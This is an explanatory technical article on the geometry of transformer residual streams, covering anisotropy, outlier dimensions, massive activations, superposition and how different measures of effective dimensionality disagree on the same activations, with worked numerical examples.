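# Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and the effective dimensionality of transformer residual streams

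## What is the residual stream, and why does its usable width matter?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each piece of text it processes. The length of that vector is the model's width. Researchers often find that most of the variation between these vectors lies along a few directions, sometimes only one, although the width allows for hundreds or thousands. This uneven use of directions is called anisotropy, and the number of directions in substantial use is the effective dimensionality. Much of the unevenness comes from outliers, which are a few coordinates, or a few pieces of text, with values far larger than the rest. The transformer's layers pass information to one another through these vectors, so a loss of usable width could reduce the model's capacity.

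### A running sum

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector, or embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of some of the information in its own vector and those of earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

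Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Blocks read from it through one linear map and write to it through another, and whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it.

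The width of the stream, d_model or *d*, is 768 in the small version of GPT-2 that many studies of anisotropy use. It is 7,168 in Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Even the larger width is small compared with the number of neurons that use the stream. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons in the layers above. They described the stream's dimensions as "memory" or "bandwidth", and saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative.

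Some recent models don't use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design in which each token has several parallel vectors of width *d*, and learned matrices mix them at every layer. Kimi K3 takes a weighted combination of up to nine earlier sources instead of simply adding them. Most of the measurements come from models that use the plain sum, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen-2.5.

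### What the blocks read

A block does not read the stream in its raw form. In the usual design, pre-norm, it reads a normalized copy and adds its output to the unnormalized original:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{block}(\text{norm}(x))$$

Every layer performs this update twice, first with attention and then with the feed-forward block (*Spectral Unlearning*, 2026). The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, $x_{\text{new}} = \text{norm}(x + \text{block}(x))$, which rescales the stream itself after each block. Xiong, Yang and colleagues showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) that this makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to rise slowly from near zero (warm-up). On a German–English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about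 34 with it. Pre-norm models did well without warm-up, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

A pre-norm model normalizes the stream itself only once, just before the unembedding, so until then the architecture doesn't limit the size of any coordinate.

Two normalization formulas are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's *d* coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

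$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i - \mu)^2$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the shift β are vectors that the model learns in training. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

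$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), hypothesizing that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling and that the recentring can be dropped. Their models performed about as well with RMSNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use it (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

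With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4, 0, 0) and (30, 40, 0, 0) into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), because it discards a vector's length and keeps its direction. If the last coordinate of the first vector is an outlier of 100, the first two coordinates come out as 0.06 and 0.08, twenty times smaller than before, although their input values are the same. A learned gain can enlarge them again, but it is the same for every token, including tokens without the outlier.

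### Features as directions

To ask how much a stream can hold, one needs a unit of content. The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", which the model represents as a direction in the stream. If feature *i* has the value $f_i$ on some token and the direction $w_i$, then the vector is approximately a weighted sum:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

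This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". It remains a hypothesis about trained models, whose features researchers don't know in advance and have to estimate.

A later block recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with some direction $v_i$. It helps to keep the two directions apart: $w_i$ is the representation vector, along which the model writes the feature, and $v_i$ is the probe vector, with which a later component reads it. The reading splits into two parts, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call signal and cross-talk:

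$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

The cross-talk, called interference, is a false signal from other features whose directions overlap with the probe. Interference is zero if all the representation vectors are orthogonal and each feature's probe equals its representation vector. But a *d*-dimensional space can hold only *d* mutually orthogonal directions.

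A model can store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some overlap between them, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard reference, and it traces the idea back to compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest useful example, which has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120° to one another. Any two directions have a dot product of −1/2, so when only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings, so two dimensions can carry three features without error when only one is active at a time.

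Features interfere when they are active together. If only the first two are active, each is read as 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so this case can't be distinguished from one where no feature is active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together. In the 2022 experiments, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them in non-orthogonal directions, which a purely linear network never did.

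The usable width of the residual stream depends as much on how later components read it as on its geometry. For example, two features can share one dimension, with one pushing the value up and the other pushing it down. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, a reader with a ReLU recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reader recovers half, however rare the features are.

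Directions 120° apart are far from orthogonal, but a plane has little room compared with higher-dimensional spaces. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.04 for a width of 768 and 0.012 for a width of 7,168. A wide model can therefore have a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions. Any two interfere little, but the interference adds up when many features are active at once. How many directions fit depends on how much total interference the components that read them can tolerate. Experiments on toy networks answer this only for toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to full-sized ones.

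### Three ways for a stream to look narrow

All of this assumes that the whole width is available. Measurements that suggest otherwise mix three effects, which we can separate in a toy stream with four tokens and four coordinates. In the first column of vectors below, each token's vector contains only that token's own content, and the four vectors are at right angles to each other. Column (a) adds the vector (3, −3, 3, −3) to every token, column (b) adds 10 to the third coordinate of every token, and column (c) multiplies the first token by 100.

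| | Content only | (a) Shared direction | (b) One large coordinate | (c) One huge token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, −3, 3, −3) | (1, 0, 10, 0) | (100, 0, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 3, −3) | (0, −1, 10, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (3, −3, 4, −3) | (0, 0, 11, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Token 4 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | (3, −3, 3, −4) | (0, 0, 10, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
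| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Share of variance on PC1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows correspond to the two senses of anisotropy. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. PC1, the first principal component, is the direction along which the vectors vary most around their mean.

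In column (a), all tokens point in almost the same direction, but they differ from one another exactly as much as before, and subtracting the mean fully restores the differences. Mu and Viswanath found such a common direction in static word vectors in 2018, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the general pattern in transformers as a narrow cone, in which even tokens with unrelated content have high cosine similarity.

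Column (b) is geometrically a special case of column (a) in which the shared direction lies along one coordinate axis. Such a coordinate is called an outlier dimension. It has its own name because no axis is special in the idealized stream of 2021. Rotating that stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. Trained models nevertheless have outlier dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that coordinate 667 averages 180 in the final layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They also point out that a coordinate can be an outlier because of high variance. If the third coordinate in the table swung between about +10 and −10 from token to token, it would account for over 99% of the variance, even though the average cosine similarity would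 fall below zero.

In column (c), the average cosine similarity stays at zero, but one token puts nearly all the variance in a single direction. Without that token, the other three spread their variance evenly over two directions, the most that three points allow. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) documents the counterpart in trained models. In LLaMA2-7B, the enormous values occur only in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first period or line break. These massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions, since both appear as a few very large coordinates. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by how many tokens they affect. An outlier dimension is extreme for at least half of all inputs, whereas massive activations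 occur only at particular positions or tokens, number about four or fewer per model, and reach roughly 1,000 times the mean.

### Is there less room for features?

In trained models the concentration can be as extreme as in the toy table. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Leaving out the first token of each text cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found two groups among the models it examined. Those with very large activations in the middle layers need only one or two components to cover 50% to 90% of the variance there, while those whose activations grow gradually need hundreds at every depth.

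Variance measures how far activation vectors spread along a direction, but reading a feature depends on whether a probe can distinguish it from everything else in the stream. A direction with a tiny share of the variance may hold nothing, or it may hold a feature that later blocks read without difficulty. A stream with thousands of coordinates but only one or two effective dimensions may therefore still have room for many features. Features confined to those one or two dimensions would have to sit at angles far from 90°, as in the 120° example, and interference would be severe. If activations occupy only part of the width, as measured by variance or cosine similarity, does the model also have fewer nearly orthogonal directions to use for features?

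## How is effective dimensionality measured?

Researchers use several measures of effective dimensionality, and on the same activations their results can differ by a factor of thousands. Most of the measures summarize a single list of numbers. To get it, one runs text through the model, collects *n* activation vectors of width *d* from one layer, subtracts their mean and stacks them as the rows of a matrix *X*. The covariance matrix is

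$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} X^\top X$$

and each of its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, is the variance along one principal component. This list is the spectrum. The singular values of *X*, written $\sigma_i$, are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so they behave like standard deviations. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives $p_i$, the share of the variance on component *i*.

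### Summaries of the spectrum

The simplest summary is PC1's share of the variance, $p_1$, which *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2023) uses as its anisotropy score for transformers. $p_1$ does not depend on how the rest of the variance is distributed. Another common choice is the number of components needed for 90% of the variance, the smallest $k$ for which $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9$. The threshold is a convention, and *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes such rules of thumb as often arbitrary.

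The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If *D* directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio is *D*. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio, because squaring makes small shares of the variance negligible.

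Effective rank replaces the squares with an entropy. Given weights $q_i$ that sum to 1, it is

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right)$$

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) computes the weights from singular values, as $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Other researchers use squared singular values, which makes $q_i = p_i$. Both versions fit the same definition, which applies to any matrix and so can be used on either the data matrix or its covariance matrix. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of the data matrix up to a constant. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the singular values of the activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared singular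 values and reports the entropy without the exponential.

Three of these summaries belong to one family, as Del Giudice shows with the Rényi entropies, a generalization of ordinary entropy:

$$n_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As *q* approaches 1, $n_q$ becomes the effective rank computed from squared singular values. At *q* = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as *q* goes to infinity it becomes $1/p_1$. Raising *q* gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues, so the estimate stays the same or falls. These measures capture how evenly variance is spread, not shape. Del Giudice describes an ellipsoid that has an effective dimensionality of 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc.

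### One spectrum, several answers

If one direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream holds 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 split the remaining 3% evenly, each of those 4,095 holds 0.03/4,095, or about 0.0000073, of the total variance.

| Measure | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share | 0.97 | 97% |
| Components for 90% of variance | 0.97 ≥ 0.90 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (0.97² + 0.03²/4,095) = 1 / 0.9409 | 1.06 |
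| Effective rank, squared singular values | exp(0.0295 + 0.3547) | 1.47 |
| Effective rank, singular values | exp(0.2045 + 7.7169) | 2,756 |

In the fourth row, the large direction contributes −0.97 log 0.97 = 0.0295 to the entropy and the small ones together contribute −0.03 log 0.0000073 = 0.3547. For the last row, we take square roots of the variances to get singular values. In units where the total variance is 1, these are √0.97 = 0.985 for the large direction and 0.002707 for each small one. The small ones add up to 11.084, so the total is 12.069. The large direction therefore has 8.16% of the weight, and the others have 91.84%, or 0.0224% each. The two entropy terms are −0.0816 log 0.0816 = 0.2045 and −0.9184 log 0.000224 = 7.7169.

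The large direction has about 132,000 times the variance of a small one but only 364 times its standard deviation. With 4,095 small directions, that difference is enough to raise the result from about one dimension to 67% of the width. The variance threshold method is just as sensitive here, because raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the count from 1 direction to 2,731.

All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. A participation ratio near 1 shows that one direction dominates the variance, and it is almost the same whether the other 3% lies along one direction or thousands. The effective rank computed from singular values depends on how that 3% is spread. However, it would still be 2,756 if the 3% were noise with the same spectrum, because a spectrum doesn't distinguish noise from content.

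### Cosine similarity and the case against it

Average cosine similarity works on the vectors directly, usually without subtracting their mean:

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

For large *n*, this is nearly the squared length of the average of the activations after each is scaled to length 1, so it measures how strongly the activations share a direction. The spectrum above doesn't determine it, because subtracting the mean removes that information.

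Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that average cosine similarity is therefore unfit to measure isotropy, which they define as equal variance in every direction. In their tests, points from an isotropic Gaussian had an average cosine similarity near 1 when the distribution was centred far enough from the origin. Distributions centred on the origin looked perfectly isotropic by this measure, even when one direction had 75 times the variance of the other. They also found that earlier studies had averaged as few as 1,000 pairs from millions of tokens, whereas they used 250,000 pairs.

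"IsoScore: Measuring the Uniformity of Embedding Space Utilization" also criticizes two other measures. The share of variance on the first *k* principal components depends on the choice of *k*, which makes models of different widths hard to compare. Intrinsic dimension, estimated from distances between nearby points, was 2 for every two-dimensional test cloud, however stretched. The paper's own measure, IsoScore, is designed to meet six conditions. It should not change when the data are shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled. It should fall as the largest variance grows relative to the rest, rise linearly with the number of equally used dimensions, and reflect every part of a cloud that combines different shapes.

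IsoScore rescales the list of eigenvalues to length $\sqrt{d}$, giving $\hat{v}$, and measures its distance from a list of ones:

$$\delta = \frac{\|\hat{v} - \mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{2(d - \sqrt{d})}}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d})\right)^2}{d}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k - 1}{d - 1}$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio (PR) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Expanding the square gives $\|\hat{v} - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = 2d - 2\sqrt{d \cdot \text{PR}}$, and substituting this makes *k* equal to PR, so IsoScore equals (PR − 1)/(*d* − 1).

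The criticism of average cosine is valid if the goal is to measure how variance is spread. A shared direction is still a real property of the activations, and it matters when comparing them by cosine similarity. IsoScore inherits the participation ratio's insensitivity to small variances. Rudman and colleagues interpret IsoScore as roughly the fraction of dimensions used uniformly, but the worked spectrum scores 0.000015 even though 4,095 of its directions have equal, small variances. Their finding that GPT-2 does not use even one dimension uniformly is therefore compatible with many low-variance directions.

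### Centring, the first token and the choice of text

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same model and still disagree, because they prepare the activations differently.

Centring matters whenever the activations share a direction. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has mean 10 and variance 1, with no correlations. The participation ratio of the centred data is 4,096. Without centring, one eigenvalue grows by 409,600, the squared length of the mean, and the ratio drops to 1.02. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its embeddings because the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum.

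One token with a very long vector can dominate the sum of squares, even after centring. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that, in uncentred data, the first direction's share of the sum of squares is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*), where *M* is the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In a 500-token prompt where the first token's vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 499, so the share is at least 95%. Centring barely lowers this share, because the mean contains only 1/500 of the long vector.

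Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include the first token and analyze one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues centre their data, discard any vector whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean, and use unsquared singular values. The discarding rule would remove the long token in the example. All three choices raise their estimate of the residual stream's effective rank, which is around 90% of the stream's width.

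The number of samples also limits the result, since *n* centred vectors span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Chun and colleagues derive a simple approximation for the participation ratio. If all coordinates are available, as they are in a language model, and the vectors have similar lengths, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

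A stream that used all 4,096 dimensions equally would appear to use about 2,048 if measured with 4,096 vectors, because eigenvalues from a sample are more spread out than the true ones. Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out the terms in which the same sample appears more than once. They tested the correction on a Llama 3 model, using the last token of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula greatly underestimated the dimensionality, although it preserved the rise and fall across layers. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) modifies IsoScore for a similar reason, using a statistical technique called shrinkage to stabilize the covariance estimate.

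This bias has little effect on a ratio already close to 1, so a shortage of samples cannot explain a reading of 1.06. Rare outliers are a separate problem because the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes them, and a random sample of 100 tokens has an 82% chance of missing a token that occurs once in 500.

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimates each token's typical vector by averaging over contexts, which leaves some random error in every dimension. This error adds a roughly equal amount to each eigenvalue. The size of the correction differs between models, because the variance that causes the error varied by a factor of 700 across training runs. Splitting the contexts into two halves and comparing them removes the error, because it is independent between the halves.

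The estimate also depends on the text used. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) draws 16 million tokens from six domains, including code, scientific papers and Wikipedia, to reduce bias towards any one of them. Adding domains can raise or lower the estimate. For example, two domains might each vary equally along 100 directions, so that each has a participation ratio of 100. If they have the same mean but share none of those directions, pooling them gives a ratio of 200. If they share all 100 directions but their means lie 40 standard deviations apart along another, the pooled ratio is about 1.6. Averaging the ratio over prompts therefore measures something different from computing it once on all the text.

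### Curved surfaces

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the data lie, even if the surface bends through a larger space. The usual estimator for transformer activations is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it takes the distance to the nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to the second nearest, $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power *m*, where *m* is the intrinsic dimension. If the points are evenly dense nearby, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows the distribution

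$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

One sorts the observed ratios to estimate *F*, plots −log(1 − *F*) against log *μ*, and fits a line through the origin. The slope of this line is the estimated dimension. Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

Such a surface can use far more linear dimensions than it has intrinsic ones. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it takes two dimensions to hold it. Adding faster oscillations gives a curve that fills a much larger space:

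$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 2048t,\ \sin 2048t)$$

A single number *t* fixes the position on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If *t* is spread evenly over the circle, all 4,096 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 4,096. Sparse features can have a similar effect without any curvature. If each token activates only one of *d* orthogonal features, with varying strength, the data lie on *d* separate lines. The data are then one-dimensional at almost every point but span all *d* dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore not evidence that the stream has too few directions for its features, because later blocks read the stream through linear maps, which can use every dimension the data span.

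TwoNN also depends on scale. When Facco and colleagues added tiny noise in 20 directions to a flat plane, the estimate stayed at 2 for about 1,000 points and rose as they sampled more points, because the nearest neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN substantially overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, reports underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. On Gaussian data with the spectrum from the worked example, a few thousand samples would give an estimate in the low hundreds, because close neighbours have nearly the same position on PC1 and differ mainly in the other directions.

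### Variation and use

All these measures describe how activations vary, but not whether the model's output depends on that variation. For example, in a network without normalization, adding a large random number along a direction that no later component reads would push the participation ratio towards 1 and leave every prediction unchanged.

Measuring how many directions the model uses requires changing the activations and observing the output. Wang and colleagues remove all the components at one layer and record how much the model's loss (its prediction error) increases. They then restore the components in order of variance, largest first, and count how many it takes to undo 99% of that increase. Because variance determines the order, this count can overstate the number of directions the output depends on. If the output depended on a single direction that ranked 3,000th in variance, the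 count would be 3,000.

The spectrum can also change without hurting performance. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models with an added pressure on every layer to align its activations with the final prediction. The participation ratio in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, but the models' prediction accuracy and their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range.

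## Why do unrelated tokens have similar activation vectors?

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences through the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and averaged the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words at each layer. If the words' vectors pointed in random directions, the average would be near zero, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The average was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

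Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and that the cone is inherent to, or at least a by-product of, the way these models add context to words. GPT-2 was especially unusual in that words from the same sentence were no more similar than random words. In its last layer, even vectors for the same word in different contexts were barely more similar than vectors for random words.

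### Splitting the similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel traced most of this similarity to a handful of coordinates. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is one too:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each term is the contribution of one coordinate. For the vectors (1, 0, 10, 0) and (0, −1, 10, 0), the third coordinate contributes 100/101, or 0.99, and the others contribute nothing. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four 12-layer models of width 768. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13% of the total. The table gives the results for each model's most anisotropic layer.

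| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% |

The middle layers show the same pattern. In layer 6 of GPT-2, three coordinates account for 74% of the average of 0.485. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five coordinates, the average fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word also became clearly more similar to each other than random words were again, so the same few coordinates had caused GPT-2's strange behavior.

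The shares in the table depend on each coordinate's mean. After every vector is scaled to length 1, a coordinate's average contribution to the cosine similarity of randomly paired tokens is the square of its mean. A coordinate whose values are spread evenly around zero therefore adds almost nothing to the average similarity, but it can still determine which pairs of tokens look similar.

To measure that effect, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate, recalculated the similarities and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained (last column of the table). In GPT-2 the remaining 767 coordinates explain 82% of the variation, so the top coordinate mostly adds a constant to every pair's similarity. In BERT they explain 5%, so a single coordinate almost completely determines which tokens count as similar.

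Average similarity remains high without the first token of a text, which often has unusual activations. In layers 2 to 11, tokens at other positions had an average similarity of 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

### What the other coordinates hold

A coordinate that dominates cosine similarity can have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this in the last four layers by setting the learned gain and shift of one coordinate at a time to zero in the normalization layer, then measuring how much 10,000 of the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not in proportion to their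 share of the similarity.

The gain acts after normalization has divided the vector by its size, so a blanked outlier still shrinks the other coordinates in that layer. The test therefore measures what the outlier's own value contributes, not how the model would behave if the outlier had never formed.

Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the rest of the vector still reflects word meaning. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosine similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings, before and after standardizing the vectors (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). Standardization improved the agreement with humans in every layer except BERT's early ones. The late layers then matched human ratings as well as the middle layers or better, although earlier studies had concluded that word meaning degrades towards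 the end of the network.

Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determine the similarities after centring. Mu and Viswanath's method, which removes the mean and the top principal components (seven here), failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy an artifact of cosine similarity, not a global property of the space. The vectors do form a cone, but it lies close to a few coordinate axes, and the other coordinates carry usable information. However, standardization doesn't guarantee that variance is spread evenly across directions. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, they still do after standardization, so they amount to one dimension.

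### Where a shared direction could come from

Splitting the similarity by coordinate shows how much each coordinate contributes, but not why training produces the similarity. Several proposed causes concern the vectors' shared mean, which centring removes.

The oldest of them starts with rare words. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, studied models with weight tying, in which one matrix serves as both the input embeddings and the unembedding. In a translation model of this kind, almost every pair of word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity. Their explanation follows from the training rule. Suppose the final vector is *h*, the correct next word is *y*, and the model gives word *i* the probability $p_i$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes the output embedding $w_i$ as follows:

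$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[i = y] - p_i)\,h$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, so the correct word's embedding moves towards *h* and every other embedding moves away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so its embedding spends nearly all of training moving away from the vectors the model produces. Rare words' embeddings receive almost the same updates and end up in the same region.

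Gao and colleagues prove this for a word that never appears in the training data. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector, the loss keeps falling however far the word's embedding moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the final vectors all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. For rare words, they prove under further conditions that the best embedding is close to the one the word would have if the model were trained only on sentences without it.

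The proof thus needs final vectors that are already lopsided. Gao and colleagues argue that LayerNorm makes this almost certain, and the formula shows why. The normalized coordinates sum to zero before the gain *γ* and shift *β* act on them, so every output *x* satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all tokens. Unless it is zero, all outputs lie on one side of a plane through the origin. This guarantee does not extend to models such as Llama and Qwen, because they use RMSNorm, which has neither the mean subtraction nor the shift. The argument is also limited to embeddings, which are only the starting point of the residual stream. Biś and colleagues extended it to activations in 2021. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), Biś and colleagues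 attributed anisotropy to a drift of all representations in one direction and found almost perfect isotropy after subtracting the mean.

The optimizer may matter as much as the rare words. In the update rule above, the changes to all the output embeddings add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so plain gradient descent can't move the average output embedding. If the rare words drift one way, the common words must move the other way by the same total amount. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A rare word has tiny gradients, so Adam enlarges its steps relative to those of a common word. The changes then no longer cancel, and the average can drift. Coupled Adam, a variant from 2025, restores the cancellation by using the same estimate for every word. With tied weights, the cancellation is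 incomplete under any optimizer because the same vectors also receive gradients as input embeddings.

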